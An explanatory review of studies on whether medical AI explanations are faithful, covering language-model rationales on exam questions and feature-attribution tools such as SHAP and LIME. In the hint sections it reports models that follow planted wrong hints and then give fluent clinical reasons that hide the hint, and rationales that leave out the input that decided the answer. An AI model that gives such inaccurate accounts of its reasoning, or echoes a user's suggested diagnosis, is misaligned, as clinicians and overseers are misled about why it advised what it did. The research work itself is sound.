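*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely the stated influences on an answer match the actual ones. It breaks a question into concepts, such as the patient's age, vital signs or refusal of treatment, and scores each concept twice, once for stated influence and once for actual influence.

One is its causal effect. The researchers change the concept, keep the rest of the question fixed, and compare the model's answers before and after. Because the same question can get different answers on different runs, they compare distributions of answers:

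CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D(P(answer | x with C set to c′) ‖ P(answer | x))

where c′ runs over the alternative values of the concept C, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

Suppose an assistant advises against more fluid in 90% of runs and for it in 10%. If deleting the mention of heart failure changes the split to 50% each, the effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the split only moves to 88% and 12%, the effect is about 0.002.

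The other score is the explanation-implied effect. This is the probability that the model's explanation presents the concept as having influenced the answer, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. Faithfulness for a question is then the Pearson correlation between the two scores across its concepts:

F(x) = correlation of CE(x, C) and EE(x, C) over all concepts C in x

A score of 1 would mean that a concept's prominence in the explanations rises in step with its effect on the answers. A score near 0 means that the explanations don't help predict the effects, and a negative score means that they tend to emphasize concepts with less effect. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

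Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question, write the edited questions and judge which concepts each explanation relied on. They collected 50 responses to each question and used a statistical model that pools information across questions, because a single question has too few concepts for a stable correlation. They applied the method to 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. They only removed concepts from these cases, rather than changing their values, because it is hard to know how a small change in a clinical value should affect the answer.

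| Model | Faithfulness on MedQA | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

On average, therefore, the explanations were somewhat informative about what affected the answers. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and the lower two intervals almost reach zero.

In one example of a low score, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, with a blood pressure of 88/55 mmHg and a pulse of 55. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented. She denies being underweight and refuses fluid and meals. The question is which long-term management would be best.

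| Concept | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: share of explanations citing it | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's answers depended most on the patient's mental status, which its explanations never mentioned. A doctor reading them would have found the reasons they gave, vital signs and refusal of treatment, convincing. GPT-4o's effects are harder to interpret because its answers hardly changed whichever of these concepts was missing. The score for this question is a correlation, which ignores the overall size of the effects, so GPT-4o's score (0.13, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.58) depends on small differences between numbers close to zero.

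The method also assumes that an editor can change one concept without touching the others, which clinical notes rarely allow. If someone deletes "heart failure" but leaves furosemide, a common heart failure drug, a model may infer the diagnosis from the prescription, which would make the measured effect too small. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails with correlated concepts and suggest changing several at once.

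McMillan and colleagues applied the same measure to 20 MedQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.17 with 92% accuracy, the larger Llama 0.22 with 78%, and the smaller Llama 0.29 with 44%, so scores rose as accuracy fell. The researchers also varied the prompt and the number of worked examples, and they conclude that prompting substantially affects faithfulness. On the medical questions, however, the intervals overlap heavily, and 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt had an interval that included zero. Twenty questions are too few to show which prompt a hospital should choose, but the results suggest that an accurate model need not give more faithful reasons than an inaccurate one.

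### Removing the evidence that a rationale cites

Other researchers have used a simpler test, called ablation. They ask a model for its answer and the evidence behind it, delete one piece of that evidence from the question, and see whether the answer changes.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested whether the inputs a model cites affect its answer, using 100 MedQA questions and three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted a passage from the question to support each one. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time with a redaction marker and ran the question again. Removing a passage changed the answer 10% of the time for GPT-5, 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini.

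They also reported that removing the cited evidence "rescued" wrong answers at a higher rate than it damaged right ones (31% against 5% for GPT-5), and took this as a likely sign that the reasons were unfaithful. But GPT-5 got only eight of the 100 questions wrong, so an average removal would correct about 2.5 answers and spoil about 4.6, which fits the fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. The cited evidence therefore helped slightly more than it hurt. Wrong answers are also often uncertain, so almost any disturbance can change them, sometimes to the right option.

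Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi published a larger test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026). Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and cited five clinical concepts in support of each answer. The researchers then removed the explicit mention of each concept and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts.

The share of cited concepts that turned out to be necessary was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times and found that the more often a model repeated its answer, the lower this share tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.47). They warn that a correct, consistent answer may come from a shortcut that the model's clinical language obscures.

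### Used, but not necessary

Deleting one input at a time tests whether each input was necessary, so it can miss inputs that the model used. Suppose a model advises a vasopressor whenever at least two of three findings are present: low blood pressure, high lactate and heart failure. If a patient has all three, deleting any one of them doesn't change the advice, because the other two are still enough. The test would find that none of the three was necessary, although the model counted all of them and a rationale that cited all three would be completely faithful. The advice would change only if at least two findings were deleted together.

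Exam questions are full of this kind of redundancy, because a fair question usually contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis. Notes also repeat information. In one example, Afolabi and colleagues redact "recurrent bacterial infections" from a case about a baby, but the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections, so the fact remains in the model's input. Good doctors would probably also keep many of their diagnoses after losing one finding, but none of these studies gave doctors the same test, so there is no human figure to compare with the 10% or the 23.3%.

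Confidence has a similar effect. If a model gives the same answer in 99% of runs, a single edit needs a very large effect to change it. Correct answers tend to be more confident, so removals will change them less often, even if the rationales behind right and wrong answers are equally faithful. This is a simpler explanation for what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox, and their finding about consistency supports it.

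Chance works in the opposite direction, because a model that varies from run to run will sometimes change its answer after a removal that had no effect. Bolla and colleagues describe no control for this, such as asking the unedited question again and counting how often the answer changes. But their consistency figures allow a rough estimate of that rate. If a model gives its most common answer in a share *c* of its runs, two runs of the same question will differ at least 1 − *c* of the time.

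| Model | Runs giving the most common answer | Minimum share of changes expected by chance | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 92% | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 27% | 28% |

The estimate assumes that the removal tests used the same randomness setting as the repeated runs, which the article doesn't specify. If they did, chance alone could explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's changes and most of MiniMax's, but much less of MedGemma's. Chance would also help explain why incorrect answers seemed to depend more on the cited evidence, since models answer less consistently when they are wrong.

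The article's worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, counts "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among the concepts that drove the answer. Neither appears in the case as printed. Both are the model's own conclusions, so it is unclear what the researchers could have deleted from the question to test them.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. When a single model was asked the same question repeatedly, its responses shared only 3% to 14% of their cited concepts. Some of this difference may be wording, if one run lists "hypotension" and the next "low blood pressure". Whatever the cause, the low overlap between two models is weak evidence that they reached their answers by different routes. A clinician who asks the same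 assistant again may also get a noticeably different list of reasons.

These problems can bias the estimates in either direction, so neither 10% nor 23.3% can serve as the share of stated reasons that are genuine. Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because it misses interactions between steps. Bolla and colleagues accept that their score can be too high or too low, but they still label concepts "cited-but-unused" when removing them made no difference. Their test cannot establish that those concepts were unused.

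The removal tests are relevant to the clinician's question of whether the system would have advised more fluid without the heart failure. Under the two-of-three rule, the advice would have been the same, because the remaining inputs were enough to produce it. "Heart failure limits tolerance of more" would still accurately report something the model counted, but a clinician who took it to be the deciding reason would be mistaken. If that clinician then learned that the old diagnosis was wrong, they might discard advice that the model would have given anyway.

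Unfaithfulness is easier to establish when a rationale omits an input that mattered than when it cites one that seems not to. If removing a cited input doesn't change the answer, the input may have been redundant. But if an input changes the answer and the rationale leaves it out, neither redundancy nor confidence can explain the mismatch, and a researcher only needs enough repetitions, or a large enough effect, to rule out chance. Claude's failure to mention the cheerleader's mental status is one example, though it comes from a single question. Hints provide many more examples.

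### Hints that change the answer

In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each of the 100 questions stating that a particular option was correct. All three models almost always followed this hint when it was right, and they still followed it in 74% to 85% of cases when it was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the wrong hinted option | Rationales that mentioned the wrong hint |
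|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0 of 100 |

An effect this large cannot be chance. In most cases the hint moved the model to the wrong option, and GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for that option without mentioning the hint. The researchers counted mentions with a program that searches for phrases such as "based on the hint". The program could have missed subtle acknowledgements, but the researchers checked samples by hand and found no disagreement.

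Claude's rationales mentioned hints more often, but only wrong ones. They mentioned none of the 100 correct hints, although some of these must have changed its answers, since its accuracy rose from 89% to 100%. Claude followed wrong hints 80% of the time, both when it mentioned them and when it didn't. A clinician would still be much better off with the acknowledgement, which at least shows where the answer came from.

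A line stating the correct option resembles a doctor typing "I think this is fluid overload, do you agree?" or pasting in a referral letter with a confident diagnosis, although nothing so blunt appears in a patient's chart. If the assistant then agrees and lists the clinical findings, the doctor may take this for a second opinion when the assistant is largely repeating the opinion it was given.

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of hints on a larger scale. They took 1,804 medical multiple-choice questions and added seven types of misleading hint, including a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline, a highlighted option and a claim that the model had previously given a certain answer. Each type came in two versions that favoured different options. Seven models answered every version. Another model judged whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint,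 and humans checked a subset.

Models differed widely in how often their rationales acknowledged the cue. QwQ-32B, an open-source reasoning model, scored 84%, while GPT-4o scored only 20% to 30%, even though it was among the models that resisted the cues best. These figures make sense only as a share of the answers that a cue had changed. The article's printed formula divides by all the answers, which would make 84% impossible for a model that usually resisted the cues. Average scores fell below 10% when the cue was a claim about the model's previous answer or a hint hidden in structured information about the question. OpenAI's o4-mini-high often returned a refusal instead of its reasoning, so the researchers could not score it.

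The same problem seems to extend to images. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about chest X-rays, with controlled changes to the text or the image. On causal attribution, the measure closest to the clinician's question about inputs, proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%, although some of the open-source models matched them on accuracy. Cues in the text shifted the explanations more than cues in the image, which is worrying when the image is supposed to be the evidence. A model that acknowledged a planted cue did not necessarily give a well-grounded explanation. The study's automatic scores agreed strongly with the judgements of four human readers on attribution, moderately on clinical fidelity and weakly on whether the tone of confidence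 was appropriate.

The hint studies prove that a fluent medical rationale can leave out the input that decided the answer, but they don't show how often this happens when that input is a lactate or a diagnosis. A model may have learned that "because you told me so" is not an acceptable reason for a diagnosis, and so leave out hints while reporting ordinary findings quite well. One irrelevant cue also had little effect on the answers. When Afolabi and colleagues gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, the models wrongly picked B in only 1% to 2% of cases, so there was hardly any influence for the rationales to leave out. Earlier studies had found models more susceptible to this cue.

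### Judging the text by its quality

Clinicians could reject unfaithful rationales if these were also badly written or medically weak. Afolabi and colleagues collected ratings that give indirect evidence on whether they are. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the three models' answers to 30 questions that members of the public had posted on a medical forum, without knowing which model had produced each answer.

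| Average rating, 1 to 5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
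| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The physicians clearly preferred GPT-5, which had not acknowledged a single hint. They saw almost no difference in logical consistency between it and Claude, which had acknowledged half of the wrong hints. Laypeople trusted all three models about equally. The physicians were judging accuracy, completeness and safety, none of which depends on whether the stated reasons are faithful. The ratings apply to answers to patients' questions, not to the exam rationales, and the raters agreed only moderately, so the ratings cannot measure how well people detect unfaithfulness. Experiments on clinicians are needed to test whether persuasive text also makes them more likely to follow bad advice.

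### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Matton and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 MedQA questions |
| McMillan and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3 (70B and 8B) | 20 MedQA questions |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini-high, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B), Llama 3.3 70B, HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | 1,804 multiple-choice questions |
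| Afolabi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 MedQA questions and 30 forum posts |
| Moll and colleagues | Six vision-language models | Questions about chest X-rays |
| Bolla and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B), MiniMax-M2.5, MedGemma-27B, OpenBioLLM-8B | 150 MedQA questions |

The three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested are the most capable commercial models in the table. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer models, which none of these studies covers. Even Bolla and colleagues, writing in September 2026, included only one closed commercial model, the much older GPT-4o-mini.

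It is unclear whether newer models give more or less faithful rationales. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o in the study by Matton and colleagues, but the difference was well within the margin of error. More capable models also tend to change their answers less often, which distorts any test that relies on getting those answers to change. Nearly all the test material consists of multiple-choice questions with a few hundred tidy words about each patient, whereas a real record may contain years of repetitive and contradictory notes. A hospital that can query its own assistant could repeat the hint test on the version it uses, with cases from its own wards, or ignore the rationale and test the effect of each input directly.

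## Can feature attributions or readable models show what drove a prediction?

A feature attribution comes from a separate calculation, unlike a language model's rationale, which the model writes itself. The software typically runs the model on many altered versions of the patient's data, then scores each input's contribution to the output. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM as the most common explanation tools in medical AI. The main alternative is a model simple enough to read without such tools.

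### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the prediction. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the value for input *i* as

φ_i = (1/M!) × Σ_R [v(S_R with i added) − v(S_R)]

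where M is the number of inputs, R runs over the M! orders in which someone could reveal them, S_R is the set of inputs revealed before *i*, and v(S) is the model's output when it knows only the inputs in S. In words, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how far the prediction moves when *i* appears, and averages that over every possible order.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for a patient with neither high lactate nor low blood pressure, 30% with high lactate alone, 20% with low blood pressure alone and 60% with both. For a patient with both findings, there are two orders in which the findings can be added to the prediction.

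| Order | Points for lactate | Points for pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 (10% to 30%) | 30 (30% to 60%) |
| Pressure first | 40 (20% to 60%) | 10 (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The values add up to 50 points, the difference between this patient's risk and the 10% starting point. This property, called completeness, makes the chart look like a full account of the prediction.

However, the chart hides the interaction between the findings. Separately they add 20 and 10 points, but together they add 50, and the method splits the extra 20 equally. A clinician who reads "lactate: 30 points" might conclude that the predicted risk would be 30% with a normal lactate, but the model would predict 20%. Suppose a second model predicts a risk of 10% with neither finding, 40% with the lactate finding alone, 30% with the pressure finding alone and 60% with both. Lactate and pressure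 would again get 30 and 20 points, but the clinician's conclusion would be correct. The chart alone doesn't show which model produced it.

The calculation also takes too long to do in full when there are many inputs. The AI Clinician's 48 inputs form more than 280 trillion subsets, so general-purpose software has to estimate the values from a sample.

### What does it mean for an input to be missing?

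The formula needs the model's output when some inputs are unknown, but most models require a value in every field. The software has to fill the gaps, commonly in one of two ways. The interventional version uses values from other patients regardless of what is known about this one, while the observational version uses values only from patients who match this one on the known inputs.

Suppose a model uses only lactate, and predicts a 10% risk when it is normal and 50% when it is high. Half of all patients have high lactate, so the average prediction is 30%. The record also includes creatinine, which is high exactly when lactate is, but the model ignores it. The two versions give different results for a patient with high lactate and creatinine.

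| Known about the patient | Interventional version | Observational version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| High creatinine only | 30% | 50% |
| High lactate only | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |
| **Points for lactate** | 20 | 10 |
| **Points for creatinine** | 0 | 10 |

In the observational version, a patient with high creatinine must also have high lactate, so learning the creatinine raises the expected prediction to 50%. Creatinine is then given half the credit, although it played no part in the prediction. Both columns are arithmetically correct, but a clinician who saw only the second would reasonably think that the patient's kidney function had counted as much as the lactate.

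Chen and colleagues found the same effect in data on 25,535 people from an American health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years without using body mass index (BMI). The interventional version attributed none of the prediction to BMI, while the observational version attributed some to it because BMI is correlated with inputs that the model did use. The researchers argue that the right version depends on the purpose. The observational version, which they call "true to the data", can reveal that a model relies on a substitute for a characteristic its developers deliberately excluded. When they tested a model of loan defaults, resetting the inputs ranked highest by the interventional version, which they call "true to the model", lowered the predicted risk much faster than resetting those ranked highest by the observational version.

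A clinician who wants to know what drove a recommendation is asking about the model, so the interventional version is the better choice. But to fill the gaps, the software combines values that may never occur together, such as high lactate and normal creatinine in the example. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated inputs, where some combinations fall well outside the training data. The model's outputs for those combinations are extrapolations, but the software still averages them with the rest. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions introduce serious issues.

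A feature's attribution also depends on the comparison group. If 90% of patients in the example had high lactate instead of half, the average prediction would be 46%, and lactate's attribution would be 4 points instead of 20, even though the model and the patient were the same. Lactate could therefore look unimportant in a chart that compares the patient with other people in septic shock, but look like the most important factor in one that uses a general ward. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

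### LIME and heat maps

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the patient's data and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. The explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original. *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension* warns that, because the copies are random, two runs on the same patient can produce different explanations, and that patients with very similar characteristics may get very different ones.

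For images, Grad-CAM and similar methods produce heat maps from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if part of the calculation changed slightly. These maps can be unstable. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a reported result in which adding 10% noise to the input reduced the stability of explanations by up to 53%. That figure depends on how the researchers measured stability, but the review also notes that an explanation can change substantially when the prediction does not.

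### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Almost always, 22 of them applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared less about differences in the scores, which most thought could not be compared across methods, than about differences in which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. In a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses came from people who either settled disagreements arbitrarily, for example by choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. The interviewees worked in technology and finance, but a hospital would have the same difficulty, because there is usually no independent record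 of what the model did.

Medical evidence on whether attribution methods agree is mixed. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy falls across a whole test set when one input is shuffled, so it was unlikely to match explanations of individual predictions. By contrast, the review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* cites work on heart tracings in which SHAP and LIME identified the same three most important features.

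Attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. The interventional and observational versions disagree about creatinine because they measure different things. Agreement between two methods is only weak evidence that they are right, since they can share an assumption. Someone can also deliberately make a model's attributions misleading while barely changing its predictions.

### What the impossibility results rule out

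In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can learn from an attribution how the model would respond if an input changed. They studied methods that, like SHAP, are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution its effect would get alone. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference case to the patient, also has both properties.

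Suppose a user wants to decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising lactate slightly would raise the predicted risk or lower it. A test's specificity is the probability that it correctly accepts the first possibility, and its sensitivity the probability that it correctly detects the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

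guaranteed specificity ≤ 1 − guaranteed sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well, with 50% for each. In the proof, two models behave in opposite ways near the patient but get the same attribution because their differences far from the patient balance the total.

In a model with a single input, that input's SHAP value is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. If a patient with a lactate of 2.0 mmol/L has a predicted risk of 30%, and the average is also 30%, lactate's attribution is zero. It is zero whether the model would still predict 30% at 2.5 mmol/L or jump to 45%. If the prediction would jump, a clinician who took zero to mean "lactate doesn't matter here" would be wrong.

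The theorem is a worst-case result for model classes flexible enough to contain the two constructed models, as neural networks usually are. It doesn't establish that attributions are uninformative for every model that hospitals use, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For a sample of cases, they used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both tasks. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

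SHAP was meant only to divide up the difference between a prediction and an average, but a clinician who asks "Would the advice have been different without the heart failure?" is asking about the effect of changing an input. Bilodeau and colleagues tested questions of this kind.

The theorem covers only inputs that can take more than a few values, and a heart failure diagnosis is either present or absent. But the same problem can arise when inputs interact. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 20% with neither heart failure nor low pressure, 10% with heart failure alone, 30% with low pressure alone and 40% with both. Heart failure lowers the risk by 10 points when revealed first and raises it by 10 when revealed second, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet deleting the diagnosis from the record of a patient with both would lower the predicted risk from 40% to 30%.

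The interventional version gives zero to any input the model never uses, so a value that differs from zero by more than sampling error shows that the model uses that input somewhere. A value of zero does not show whether the model uses the input. If the hour at which someone ordered the lactate test had a large bar, the hospital would have found something worth investigating.

### An effect on the prediction is not an effect on the patient

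Even a perfect attribution would describe the model, not the disease. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrated this with simulated patients whose causes of kidney disease they had set. They trained a model on 20,000 hospital patients using only smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. It predicted well on 100,000 new simulated patients, with an area under the curve of 0.80 and accurate probabilities.

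SHAP ranked insulin as the most important input, although insulin had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the kidney disease and the insulin prescriptions, but it was not among the model's inputs. SHAP ranked smoking last, although it was a cause, because it acted through high blood pressure, which was already an input. Older age lowered the predicted risk even though it raised the real risk. The training data included only hospital patients, and the younger ones were more likely to have been admitted because of kidney disease.

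The model can still be a useful risk score, because an insulin prescription is a good marker of kidney disease in these patients. The SHAP chart correctly showed that the model relied on it. But a doctor who treated the chart as advice and stopped the insulin would do nothing for the kidneys and would probably harm the patient.

The distinction between association and cause matters more for treatment recommendations than for risk scores. A risk score can rely on any association that continues to hold, whatever its cause. A recommendation to start a vasopressor implies that the patient will do better with the drug than without it, which is a causal claim. Suppose an attribution correctly shows that high lactate drove the recommendation. The attribution would look the same whether vasopressors help patients with high lactate or doctors in the training data gave them early to the high-lactate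 patients they expected to recover.

Carriero and colleagues' results also make it harder to use attributions as a plausibility check. A clinician who saw that older age lowered the predicted risk might well reject the model, even though its predictions were sound for hospital patients like those in the training data.

### Should clinicians rely on explanations for individual patients?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise Ghassemi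 and colleagues' main point about individual patients as the claim that users often cannot tell whether a particular explanation makes sense, so they fall back on intuition.

The other leading critique is *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021). According to Hatherley and colleagues' 2025 defence of post-hoc explanation, Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold" because they are rationalisations that only seem to provide understanding. Hatherley and colleagues also attribute to them the concern that a justification is a poor guide to action if it isn't the real reason. For example, if a manager rejects a proposal for lack of money but is really protecting their own job, finding the money won't change the decision. Similarly, if heart failure has the largest bar on a chart but made no difference to the advice, correcting a mistaken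 diagnosis won't change the advice. This is a strong objection to using a chart to decide what to do next, and the results on counterfactual questions support it.

Cinà and colleagues reply that individual explanations are unreadable mostly when the input is an image, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. With health records, however, a clinician knows what BMI and glucose are and can consider whether they should matter for this patient.

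Clear input names help, particularly when an input is obviously wrong or out of place. If the attribution chart gives weight to a diagnosis the patient never had, the clinician has a reason to distrust the output. But a clear name doesn't show that the model used the input sensibly. Creatinine and blood pressure are both clear names, but in the earlier example creatinine received ten points without being used, and a sepsis dataset has paired a blood pressure with the wrong time step. Attributions in health records are therefore better for raising suspicion about a prediction than for justifying confidence in it.

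Hatherley and colleagues (2025) offer a different defence, arguing that an explanation doesn't have to reproduce a model's calculations if it improves the user's functional understanding, including the ability to predict how the output will change when the inputs do. They cite a study in which post-hoc explanations had this effect. This is the most useful version of the defence because a hospital can test it, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients failed to meet this standard in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. The defence therefore works only for a method that has passed such a test on the model in question.

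Their comparison with people is less persuasive. Experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and colleagues still rely on those explanations. This is a good reason not to demand perfection from software, but it doesn't show that a particular chart is informative. Hatherley and colleagues also cite evidence that heat maps made radiologists more accurate, but that doesn't establish whether the maps were faithful.

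Validation, which Ghassemi and colleagues prefer to explanation, has weaknesses too. Cinà and colleagues object that hospitals don't have to choose between the two. They point out that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often have unrepresentative participants and can quickly become outdated, so it would help to discard implausible models before a trial begins. A reviewer might then discard a good model, such as the simulated kidney model, because of its odd result for age. But some odd results reveal a danger that validation would miss, as researchers discovered with pneumonia.

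### Additive models and the asthma rule

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(risk) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

Here g is usually the log-odds, b is a constant, and each f is a curve that anyone can plot. SAPS 3 works similarly, with steps instead of curves. Some versions of the model add a few terms for pairs of inputs, which a developer can draw as a grid. In the basic model, an input's interventional Shapley value on the log-odds scale is the height of its curve at this patient's value minus the curve's average height. The clinician can read the curve directly, without a separate explanation.

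In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma in the records had in fact died less often, because doctors regarded their pneumonia as an emergency and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment reduced their mortality. A neural network was more accurate than the rules, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could see what else it had learned. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairs of inputs. The asthma effect appeared as a separate term, which an expert could correct or remove.

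Ordinary validation would not have caught this mistake, because patients with asthma in the test data had received the same intensive treatment, and a model that predicted low mortality for them would have scored well. The model would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide which patients to send home, which was the purpose of the project. As with insulin, the association was accurate but would have been harmful as a basis for treatment.

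The example is a good argument for readable models, but it is an unusually easy case because doctors know that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia. A curve for bicarbonate or platelet count could be wrong for the same reason and still look reasonable. Carriero and colleagues stress that their warning about causes applies equally to models that are transparent by design.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

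The philosopher Alex John London argues that choosing simpler models can reduce accuracy and harm patients. He calls a blanket preference for them "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits will make up for the lost accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues give three replies in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. First, clinicians sometimes care more about understanding an output than about its accuracy, for example when software only draws their attention to part of an image. Second, accuracy helps patients only if clinicians respond well to the output, and they may ignore a system they can't understand. Third, Hatherley and colleagues question whether the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is as real as London assumes.

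The last reply is the easiest to check. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023) uses an intensive care database to compare models that predict whether doctors would prescribe antibiotics.

| Model | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.57 |
| INTERPOLE (readable) | 0.65 |
| POETREE (readable) | 0.68 |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery (readable) | 0.82 |
| Recurrent neural network (opaque) | 0.83 |
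| LSTM, another recurrent network (opaque) | 0.84 |

London's warning would be justified if logistic regression were the only readable option, but the gap with the best readable model is only 0.02. However, some models described as readable are only partly so. Contextualized Policy Recovery gives a clinician a set of coefficients for each decision, but a recurrent neural network sets those coefficients from the patient's history. The clinician can see that the weight on an input has changed since yesterday but not why the network changed it.

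*POETREE* (2022) found a similar trade-off with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Users surveyed for the paper rated a fixed tree the easiest model to understand, but it matched doctors' decisions poorly because it did not account for earlier events. POETREE's trees, which adapt to the patient's history, matched those decisions better and ranked second for understandability.

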